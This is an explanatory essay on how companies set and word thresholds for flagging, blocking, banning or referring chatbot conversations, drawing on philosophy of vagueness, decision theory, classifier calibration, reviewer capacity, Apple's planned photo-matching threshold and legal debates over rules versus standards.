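# Vague thresholds for flagging or blocking AI outputs, and how to specify them

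## What a threshold consists of and how it can be vague

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems screen what users type and what the systems write back. Nearly all of it is harmless. For the rest, a company needs a threshold, which is the whole standard for what it looks at, how much of that is enough for it to act, and what it then does. The mildest action is to flag a conversation, or mark it for further checking. A company can also block an output before it reaches the user, ban the account, or refer the case to the police or another outside body.

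Some thresholds are numbers. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) gives each message a score, and the system flags or blocks the message when the score reaches a fixed value, the cut-off. Other thresholds are phrases in a written policy, such as "credible threat", and someone has to judge whether a case fits the phrase. Two people may judge the same case differently, and so may one person at different times. Both kinds of threshold often apply to the same conversation.

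### One conversation and four decisions

Suppose a man spends three evenings telling a chatbot about a former business partner who owes him money. On the first evening, he writes that he could kill the partner. The company's classifier scores the message 0.62 for violence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system flags the conversation because the score is above the cut-off of 0.5. On the second evening, he asks how to follow a car without the driver noticing. The chatbot drafts an answer, but another classifier scores the draft 0.83 against a cut-off of 0.8, so the man gets a refusal instead. After the third evening, a reviewer reads everything, decides that it breaks the policy on threats, and bans him. An investigator then considers whether to report him to the police, but closes the file because he has named no day or weapon.

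| Decision | What the company looks at | How much is enough | Over what period | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The user's message | Violence score of 0.5 or more | One message | A classifier | A reviewer gets the conversation |
| Block | The chatbot's draft answer | Danger score of 0.8 or more | One answer | Another classifier | The user sees a refusal |
| Ban | The whole conversation | "Threatens another person" | Three evenings | A reviewer | The account closes |
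| Refer | The conversation and the account's history | "Serious and credible danger" | Everything on file | An investigator | The police get the case |

Every threshold has the parts listed in the columns, and a policy that omits one is incomplete. The period is the easiest part to forget. A reviewer who sees only the question about following a car has much weaker evidence than one who has also read the messages from the evening before.

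OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, flag suspicious activity. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. A case can meet the threshold for a ban but not the one for notifying the police, as happened with an account that OpenAI banned in June 2025.

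### Counting the errors

In any of these decisions, the company can wrongly act on a harmless case or miss a harmful one. Suppose the company handles a million conversations in a month and 400 of them contain a plan to hurt someone. That share, 0.04%, is realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

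| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 9,680 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 989,920 | 990,000 |
| Total | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

These counts give five measures. The formulas for the last three are standard and appear, for example, in Google's developer guide to classification.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that really are harmful: 400 of 1,000,000, or 0.04%.
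- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the system flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags: 320 of 400, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9,680 of 999,600, or about 0.97%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 320 of 10,000, or 3.2%.

The system wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones so heavily that about 97 of every 100 conversations sent to a reviewer are harmless. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a system that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time.

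All these figures depend on someone being able to tell which 400 conversations belong in the "harmful" column. If the policy's wording does not settle that, the column's total is uncertain, and so are recall and precision.

### Four faults in the wording

The policy sentence "Flag a conversation in which the user shows serious hostility toward another person" is vague. On the widely accepted account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and what matters is whether further inquiry could settle them. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging him by eye, and calculating his body mass index may settle the question. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle. A reviewer could have an angry user's whole transcript, know his history and read his intentions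 correctly, and still have no answer to whether his hostility is "serious", so gathering more evidence would not help.

Adding a middle category does not help much either. People are unsure where day ends and twilight begins, just as they are unsure where day ends and night begins. A company that sends "possibly serious" cases to a senior reviewer has two vague boundaries instead of one, because it must separate those cases from both the serious and the non-serious ones.

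One way to model a vague word is as a cut-off that varies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with the word "tall". With a fixed cut-off at 180 cm, every man above that height is tall and no man below it is. If the cut-off instead varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm counts as tall half the time and a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time. Similarly, if reviewers each have their own cut-off for "serious", the share who call an output serious would rise gradually with its severity. Their average cut-off could also shift over the months without any change to the policy's wording.

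Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness. The rule "Refer any case in which a user threatens a child" is ambiguous because "child" can mean a young person or someone's offspring of any age, and a man who threatens his forty-year-old son is covered only by the second meaning. The writer can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but this doesn't settle borderline cases. If they meant young people, it may still be unclear whether a seventeen-year-old counts. Specifying "under eighteen" then stipulates a new meaning rather than reporting what "child" meant all along. Policy writers are free to do this, provided they do it openly.

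Real settings have this fault too. In Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, the option to block only "high" content blocks whatever has a high probability of being unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example of two sentences, one in which a robot punched the speaker and one in which it slashed the speaker up. The first might get the higher probability, although the second is arguably worse. In Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a setting of the same name by default blocks content when either the probability or the severity is high, so a developer who moves from one service to the other and keeps the same setting gets a different threshold.

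"Ban any user who sends three death threats within thirty days" looks much tighter because it gives a count and a period, but "user" can still be unclear. The word is clear while people do their own typing. But suppose someone hands an account to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent sends three threats that the account's owner never sees. The earlier use of the word doesn't settle whether the user sent them. In a 1945 paper, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture, meaning that however carefully people define a term, it may meet a new case that the definition does not settle. His example was gold, which chemists can identify precisely. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation, the definition would not settle whether it was gold. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture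 and Analyticity*, quote his contrast with vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

Philosophers disagree about how vagueness and open texture are related. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann was wrong to see open texture as the possibility of vagueness, while Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether one is a kind of the other. A policy writer doesn't need to settle this, because the two call for different responses either way. More precise wording shrinks the borderline region that people already know about. The writer can only deal with an unforeseen case once it turns up, either by deciding it and recording the decision or by coining a new term, as people did with "biological" and "gestational" mothers after medicine made it possible for these to be different women.

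The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with a now-famous example. In a 1958 article, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*, he imagined a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. The ban plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is debatable. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why no drafter can eliminate the penumbra. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their own aim is unsettled for cases they have not imagined. The people who banned vehicles had decided to keep the park quiet even if that meant excluding cars, but they had not considered whether to exclude a child's electric toy car too, so someone has to decide that when the case arises.

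Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further, holding that the language of a rule never decides a case by itself, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that citizens mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but few would say the ban on vehicles was aimed at it. The same problem arises when a novelist uses a chatbot to draft a kidnapper's threats. The words are threats in the plainest sense, but they hardly fall within the purpose of a policy against threats.

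The last way a threshold can be vague is by leaving open what to do when a case meets it. "Detailed plans to injure another person are unacceptable" may be clear about which cases it covers without specifying whether a reviewer should flag, block, ban or refer. Two reviewers who agree about the conversation can then treat the user differently. Sometimes a company leaves the action open on purpose. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use its classifier, includes a still from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat such scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. A film archive can reasonably allow that image while a children's site blocks it. Leaving the action open does harm when nobody who later applies the threshold specifies one.

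### Exact numbers on top of judgment

Thresholds range from measurable criteria to open standards. A measurable criterion, such as an amount or a count, is a test that different people can apply to the same facts with the same result. An open standard, such as "reasonable", "credible" or "serious", leaves its content to the judgment of whoever applies it. Hart contrasted a rule against killing, which is fairly definite, with a hypothetical duty of "due respect for human life", which is a variable standard. Most policy sentences lie somewhere between the two. For example, "names a target, a method and a date" lists three things a reader can check for, but deciding whether "the guy at the gas station" names a target still takes some judgment.

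Anyone can check that a score of 0.62 is above a threshold of 0.5, but the score itself depends on human judgment, because the classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Markov and colleagues describe the boundaries of their categories as "inherently subjective". They found that when instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own views and labelled inconsistently, so they met regularly with the annotators to discuss borderline cases and rewrote the instructions with more examples. This made the labels more consistent, though they still depended on judgment. OpenAI's current classifier also learns partly from expert annotation, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

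*Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, uses two exact thresholds that rest on such judgments. For testing, a text belongs to a category such as hate if at least 60% of annotators put it there (six out of ten, for example), and the classifier's own score has a cut-off of 0.5. The developers say they treat safety as social consensus, not objective truth. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service due to close on 31 December 2026, gives a numerical score for "toxicity". Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and all three adjectives are open standards.

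In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much the labels depend on the labeller. They had five language models label the same chatbot answers on drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. They also studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters marked answers as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not address clearly. Still others seemed to hold different values. Developers usually take a majority vote over such labels, and the resulting "safe" or "unsafe" does not show any of these three causes of disagreement. Even with a fixed cut-off, the meaning of the score therefore still depends on how the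 annotators read the policy.

### Why a flag rate moves

Suppose the company from the earlier example flagged 10,000 out of a million conversations in May and 13,000 out of a million in June. The increase has three possible explanations: the cases changed, someone changed the threshold, or its application drifted. Drift is a change in how a threshold is applied to similar cases without anyone having decided to change it.

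The arithmetic shows why the total cannot tell these apart:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The company sees the left side, which several quantities on the right can change. If recall and the false positive rate have stayed the same, 13,000 flags mean that harmful conversations have risen from 400 to about 4,200, which would be alarming. But the number of harmful conversations may not have changed at all. The company may have lowered its cut-off to 0.45 and flagged 3,000 more harmless conversations. Or the cut-off may have stayed at 0.5 while the supplier updated the classifier, so that a message that used to score 0.47 now scores 0.52. What a threshold covers can therefore change even when it is stated as an exact number, just as it can when it is stated in words. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that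 policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

The false positive rate would not always show whether the system or the messages had changed. A violent new film could prompt many people to talk harmlessly about murder in June, and the rate would rise even though the system treated every message just as it would have in May. To distinguish the two explanations, the company can run a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed verdicts, through the system in both months. If the results are the same, the messages have probably changed. If the results differ, the company's record of decisions should show whether anyone intended the difference.

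The same problem arises in Meta's figures for enforcement actions on Facebook, such as removals. Meta (2022) reported that actions on spam rose from 734 million to 1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2022 because spammers attacked more, which is a change in the cases. Actions on terrorist content rose from 13.5 million to 16.7 million because harmless videos had been added by mistake to the bank of known material. Nobody had decided to remove harmless videos, so this was sudden drift. Meta's *Content actioned* includes a warning against using such totals to measure how well the company finds violations. In early 2025 the threshold itself changed. Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations, and its removals of hateful posts fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.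 The digital rights group SMEX pointed out that Meta had also adopted new definitions of a violation that January, so a lower total does not necessarily mean less harmful content.

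## Decision theory: where a cut-off should sit

After a classifier scores a conversation, someone still has to choose the score at which the company acts. Decision theory has a rule for choosing it, based on how bad it is to act on a harmless conversation and how bad it is to miss a harmful one.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

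(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 99), and the company should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1%, even on a conversation that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that a bank can likewise rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan adds that the costs need not be in money (they can be wasted time, or the severity of an illness) and that multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the decision, so only their ratio matters.

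C_FN, the loss assigned to a false negative, should count only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a police visit would stop one planned attack in ten, the loss from not reporting a planner is a tenth of the harm of an attack, plus the value of anything else the visit would have achieved.

The right cut-off also depends on the stakes. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it passes 23%. Similarly, a company should need less certainty to act on a threat to bomb a school than on a threat to break a car window. A single cut-off for "violence" can't account for this difference, and neither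 can a setting like Google's for Gemini, which ignores severity.

### Every cut-off implies a cost ratio

By the same rule, a company that acts at a probability of t or more behaves as though a miss were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm.

| Cut-off | Implied view of the costs |
|---|---|
| 1% | A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | A miss is 4 times as bad |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
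| 80% | A false alarm is 4 times as bad as a miss |
| 99% | A false alarm is 99 times as bad |

A cut-off implies a judgement about the relative costs of errors, even if nobody thought about those costs. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a cut-off of 0.5. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, do this by default, according to its documentation, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls the default "most likely not optimal". A developer who keeps the default when screening for murder plots is treating an unnecessary review as just as bad as a missed plot.

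Each action needs its own cut-off because the harm from a mistake depends on the action. An unnecessary review takes a few minutes of someone's time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger. A wrongful block leaves a harmless user without an answer, and a wrongful referral may send armed officers to a family's home.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. For a company, human review is the test. Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 unit to a review, 100 to a wrongful referral and 900 to a missed danger. With no reviewers, it should refer any case where the probability of danger is above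 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. With reviewers who never make a mistake, it should send them every case between 1/900, or about 0.11%, and 99%. Above 99%, it should refer the case without review, because the loss from a review is greater than the expected loss from a wrongful referral. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range in which review is worthwhile.

Google researchers Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* that a model that removes harmless items from a review queue needs a minimum recall, since nobody will look at what it discards. A model that escalates urgent items past the reviewers needs a minimum precision. In a pilot on a Google queue covering more than 20 policies, their model could decide 41.5% of the items automatically with a recall of 95.1%, which means it missed about one violating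 item in 20.

### A hundred dangerous conversations in a hundred million

Precision was 3.2% in the earlier example of a million conversations, and it falls much further when the harm is rarer. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations in a week, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the dangerous conversations and about 100,000 of the others (0.1% of 99,999,900). The service then runs a second check on the flagged conversations, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

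| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | about 1,000 | about 7.5% |

Before any check, the odds that a conversation is dangerous are about 1 to 1 million. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous conversation as a harmless one (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 1,100. The second check multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 12. For half the flags to be correct with the classifier alone, at the same recall, the company would need a false positive rate of about one in 1.1 million.

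Given these odds, referring all 1,081 remaining cases to the police makes sense only if missing a dangerous person is at least 12 times as bad as sending officers to a harmless one. Referring everything the classifier flagged, without the second check, would make sense only if missing a dangerous person were more than 1,100 times as bad.

The second check's 1% false positive rate is easy to get wrong because the company has to measure it on harmless conversations that the classifier has already flagged. These include crime fiction and angry jokes, which are harder to clear than a request for a recipe. If the second check is another model that makes the same mistakes, its false positive rate on those conversations might be 20%. The company would then be left with 20,000 harmless cases and a precision of 0.4%.

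Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false positive rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% would only reduce the share of real alarms to 58%, so the false positive rate matters far more than recall here.

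Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, although nobody had yet tested this in computer security. He mentions old advice to burglars to tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If reviewers react in the same way, a low cut-off can lead them to catch fewer dangerous cases, even though more of those cases reach them.

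The same false positive rate is much less of a problem where harm is common. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false positive rate of 1% sends the analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, but the team also receives 500 phishing emails, so nearly half the emails that a high-recall filter flags would be phishing.

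### The trade-off between recall and false alarms

Lowering a cut-off catches more harmful cases and flags more harmless ones. If someone plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, the result is a curve, and choosing a cut-off means choosing a point on it. Writing b for the base rate, a small step down is worth taking as long as

b × C_FN × (gain in recall) > (1 − b) × C_FP × (rise in the false positive rate)

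When b is one in a million, the left side is tiny unless a miss does enormous harm, so the company should stop early. Changing the cut-off only moves the company along its existing curve, while a better classifier can move the whole curve, giving more recall for the same number of false alarms.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured this trade-off on real posts. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022, and an estimated 0.29% were hateful. The researchers then tested the best classifier they could find for each language. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall. Flagging the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores would catch about half of the hateful ones, but only around 4.5% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. Many of the false alarms contained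 insults or swearing but did not attack a protected group. The researchers expect better models to improve the trade-off only up to a point, because human annotators agree only moderately about where hate speech begins.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

The expected-cost rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, describes a classifier as calibrated when a fraction p of the cases it scores at p are positive. If only 300 of 1,000 conversations scored at 0.9 are harmful, the classifier is overconfident, and a company that treats the score as a probability will act far too often.

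Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's verdicts into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports this error for nine guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Even the best had an average error of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

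Some newer models still have this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was the best of the models they tested at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its average calibration error was 13.8%, compared with 8.75% for their own model. A company can use good ranking to review the worst cases first, but it needs accurate probabilities if it wants to act at a 1% probability of harm.

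Scores can also bunch together so tightly that moving the cut-off achieves little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and reports that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard model that gave just a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, and a simple rescaling of its scores cut this to 1.5%. Better calibration can also save work. In *UniGuard* (2026), a small guard model decided cases when it was confident and passed on the rest. Training to improve its calibration raised the share of cases it decided from two-fifths to about three-quarters.

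Even a perfectly calibrated classifier goes wrong when the base rate changes. Developers often train on sets in which harmful examples are much more common than in real use. Elkan shows how to correct the scores, provided that harmful cases still look like the harmful cases in training and harmless ones like the harmless ones:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in training)

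If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is harmful. In a service where 0.04% of conversations are harmful, as in the earlier example of a million conversations, the same score means odds of about 1 to 280, or a probability of roughly 0.36%.

A company can check the score against its own traffic by labelling a random sample and measuring what share of cases at each score are harmful. If the harm is very rare, however, the sample may contain no harmful cases. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because it requires only harmless examples. *ConformalGuard* uses labelled cases to set a cut-off that keeps this rate near a target, but its guarantee depends on future cases resembling the labelled ones.

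### When staffing sets the cut-off

In practice, the number of reviewers may determine the cut-off. Suppose each reviewer can read 1,000 conversations a week. The service with 100 million conversations would need about 100 reviewers for its 100,090 flags. If it has only ten, it must raise the cut-off until only about 10,000 conversations are flagged, however harmful a miss would be. If two of the ten leave, it must raise the cut-off again, and some conversations that the full team would have read go unread, although neither the policy nor the danger has changed.

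The expected-cost rule can account for a shortage of reviewers, because reviewing a harmless conversation takes time from another case, which raises the cost of a false alarm. Large platforms try to use reviewers' time well by ranking cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a review system at Meta that orders posts by how many people are likely to see them, how severe the violation would be and how long the review would take. Reviewers also receive some posts that a classifier has already removed, if their scores fall below a manually set threshold. *QUEST* (2021) used simulated queues to look for good settings, since the best use of reviewers depends on the thresholds chosen for every market and queue.

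Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system for Twitter, with reviewers starting from the posts that combined high hate scores with high engagement. The moderators Twitter reported having would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful posts, averaged across six languages. The researchers deliberately assumed slower review than platforms probably use, so the real figure could be higher. They also estimated that preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. A cut-off based on "limited capacity" is therefore partly a budget decision, and the company should say so when it explains the threshold.

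### Apple's threshold of 30 images

Companies seldom publish the reasoning behind a cut-off, but Apple (2021) did so for a planned system to find known child sexual abuse images in its iCloud Photos service. A user's device would convert each photo into a short code and compare it with codes from a database of known images. Apple could learn about the matches only after an account had enough of them. Staff would then review low-resolution copies, and if they confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

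Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion. It ran 100 million ordinary photos through the system and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed an error rate of one photo in a million. That is about 33 times the rate measured on the ordinary photos, although Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude (100 times). Apple also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one it held. These assumptions gave an initial threshold of 30 matching images.

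A rough calculation shows why the company required many matches. If errors are independent, the number of false matches in a library of N photos follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with an average of N/1,000,000. A threshold of one match would wrongly flag about 1% of accounts with 10,000 photos. A threshold of five would meet the one-in-a-trillion target for those accounts. A library of a million photos would need a threshold of 15, and 30 is enough for a library of five million.

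The weak point is the assumption that matches are independent, since thirty nearly identical photos of the same scene could all match for the same reason. Another objection, from an analysis published by the privacy research group Open Privacy, is that outsiders knew almost nothing about the photos in Apple's test and so could not tell whether they resembled people's real libraries.

Apple fixed a limit on false alarms and accepted whatever recall that left, rather than weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Someone with 20 known abuse images would have gone unreported, even though 20 false matches in an ordinary library would be practically impossible on Apple's assumptions. However, the design made the threshold unusually hard to change in secret. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains that the encryption itself kept the company from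 reading matches below the threshold, and Apple promised to publish the threshold for each version of its operating systems.

Apple still put the plan on hold in September 2021 after widespread criticism (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023), and dropped it in December 2022. In a statement that Gizmodo reported, Apple said that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". That objection applies to any search of people's photos, so no choice of cut-off could have answered it. Victims later sued Apple for not scanning, but a US court dismissed their complaint, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026). The court held that Apple was protected by the law shielding online services from liability for users' content, though the case could still go to appeal.

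### Can anyone price a wrongful police visit?

Many people will object that some of these harms can't be measured in numbers. A family's fear, a neighbour's suspicion and the small chance that an officer shoots someone can't be added up and compared with a murder. Medicine has the same difficulty, since nobody can say exactly how much an unnecessary mastectomy harms a woman who feared cancer.

The usual reply is that choosing a cut-off weighs these things against each other anyway, even if nobody discusses the ratio. A company that refers all 1,081 cases from the earlier example accepts about 12 wrongful visits for each dangerous person it reports. If it refers none, it has decided that reporting 81 dangerous people doesn't justify 1,000 wrongful visits.

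This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the implied trade-off is a good one or that anyone intended it. A cut-off of 0.5 on a badly calibrated score is weak evidence of what its designers value, and a cut-off that follows from staffing may reflect only last year's budget. A wrongful visit mostly hurts the harmless user, while the company may worry more about the headlines after a missed attack, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off for referrals too low. Some people would reject the trade-off, holding that the police should never visit someone without specific evidence against that person, however many attacks a looser rule might prevent. A company can respect that view by making such evidence a separate requirement, but it should admit that it will then miss some attacks.

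The rule does not need an exact figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If everyone consulted thinks that missing a dangerous person is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a wrongful visit, the cut-off belongs between about 1% and 9%. That range is wide, but it rules out 50%, while the phrase "credible risk" rules out much less. Under that wording, one reviewer may refer cases at a 5% probability of violence and a colleague only at 40%. The first is then treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm and the second as one and a half times as bad, and they may not realise that they disagree.

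## Legal theory: exact rules against open standards

A company could settle a disagreement like that one by writing down exactly what a reviewer must find before referring a case to the police. Lawmakers face the same choice between exact and open wording when they draft a law. Legal scholars usually call an exact law a rule and an open one a standard, and they have argued for decades about when exactness is worth its drawbacks.

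### Kaplow's model

The best-known economic analysis, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule covers before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard covers afterwards. Kaplow's later *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the substances nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a judge to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

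Whether the law is a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out which substances are hazardous. Lawmakers who write a rule do that research once, at the start. A standard takes them little work to write, but every factory owner then has to guess what a judge would decide, and every judge has to work it out. Rules therefore save effort overall when similar cases come up often. If cases are rare and each is different, most of the work that goes into a rule is wasted.

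Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, s the saving each time someone applies it, and n the number of decisions. The rule is cheaper overall when

n × s > W

Suppose a company decides whether to flag each of a million messages a day and whether to refer each of twenty cases a year to the police. In this invented example, an exact rule for either decision costs $200,000 to research, test and write, while a sentence containing the word "serious" or "credible" costs $5,000. An AI judge (a language model that reads the policy and the message) costs one cent per message to weigh "serious hostility" and a tenth of a cent to check a short list of features. An investigator and a lawyer spend $1,500 worth of time per case deciding whether a danger is "credible", or $300 worth if they use a checklist.

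| | Flagging a message | Referring a case |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 365 million | 20 |
| Extra cost of writing a rule | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Saving per decision | $0.009 | $1,200 |
| Saving per year | About $3.3 million | $24,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | About three weeks | About eight years |

The company clearly should write a rule for flagging. But for referrals, the product and the ways people misuse it will probably change long before a rule saves enough work to justify writing it.

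These sums cover only the cost of deciding, and for referrals the cost of a mistake matters far more. If the checklist caused one more wrongful police visit a year than careful judgment would, and the company put the harm of a visit at $50,000, the checklist would never pay for itself. If it prevented one such visit a year, it would pay for itself in under three years. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires evidence about which leads to more mistakes, as well as about frequency.

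The number of referrals also understates how many people need to understand the policy. In Kaplow's model, a standard is costly for everyone who has to work out in advance how it applies to them. The company may report only twenty people a year, but millions may wonder whether it would report them. If two million users each held back one harmless question in a year and lost ten cents' worth of help, the total loss would be $200,000, enough to justify the cost of the rule.

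An exact rule only helps the people who learn it, though. Kaplow cites complex rules about which roads hazardous cargo may use. Most drivers ignore them, but the few who regularly carry such cargo learn them, which is enough to make the rules worthwhile. Similarly, most users will never read a chatbot company's policy on threats, but crime novelists and journalists who cover extremism might.

Kaplow judges how rule-like a law is by how much people can know in advance, whatever its wording. If everyone knows that judges will follow a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a rule. By the same test, a cut-off of 0.5 on a violence score is a rule for the company but hardly one for the user, who can't tell beforehand what score a message will get.

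Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules can be more detailed than standards, though people often assume the opposite. Tax codes, for example, draw many more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked how much tax a person should pay. A reviewer with ninety seconds for each conversation will likewise apply "serious hostility" crudely. Detail also helps little if nobody applies it accurately. When reviewers choose almost at random among five grades of threat, the five grades are hardly more useful than one.

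### Over- and under-inclusion

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) describes the main drawback of exact rules, which is that they pick out cases by features that only roughly match the harm they are meant to prevent. They therefore cover some harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and miss some harmful conduct (under-inclusion).

Suppose reviewers must refer anyone who names a target, a method and a date. This rule covers a novelist whose fictional kidnapper names all three, and it misses a man who says he will shoot his colleagues but doesn't say when. Over-inclusion produces false positives and under-inclusion lowers recall, even if every reviewer applies the rule perfectly.

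More detail fits a rule more closely to the harm, but it costs money and can create new problems. An exception for fiction protects novelists, but someone has to define fiction, and a person planning real harm may present the plan as a story. Ehrlich and Posner treat precision as an expense, so lawmakers should keep adding detail only while each addition prevents more harm than it costs. Rules also fit worse over time, because the harm takes new forms while the wording stays the same.

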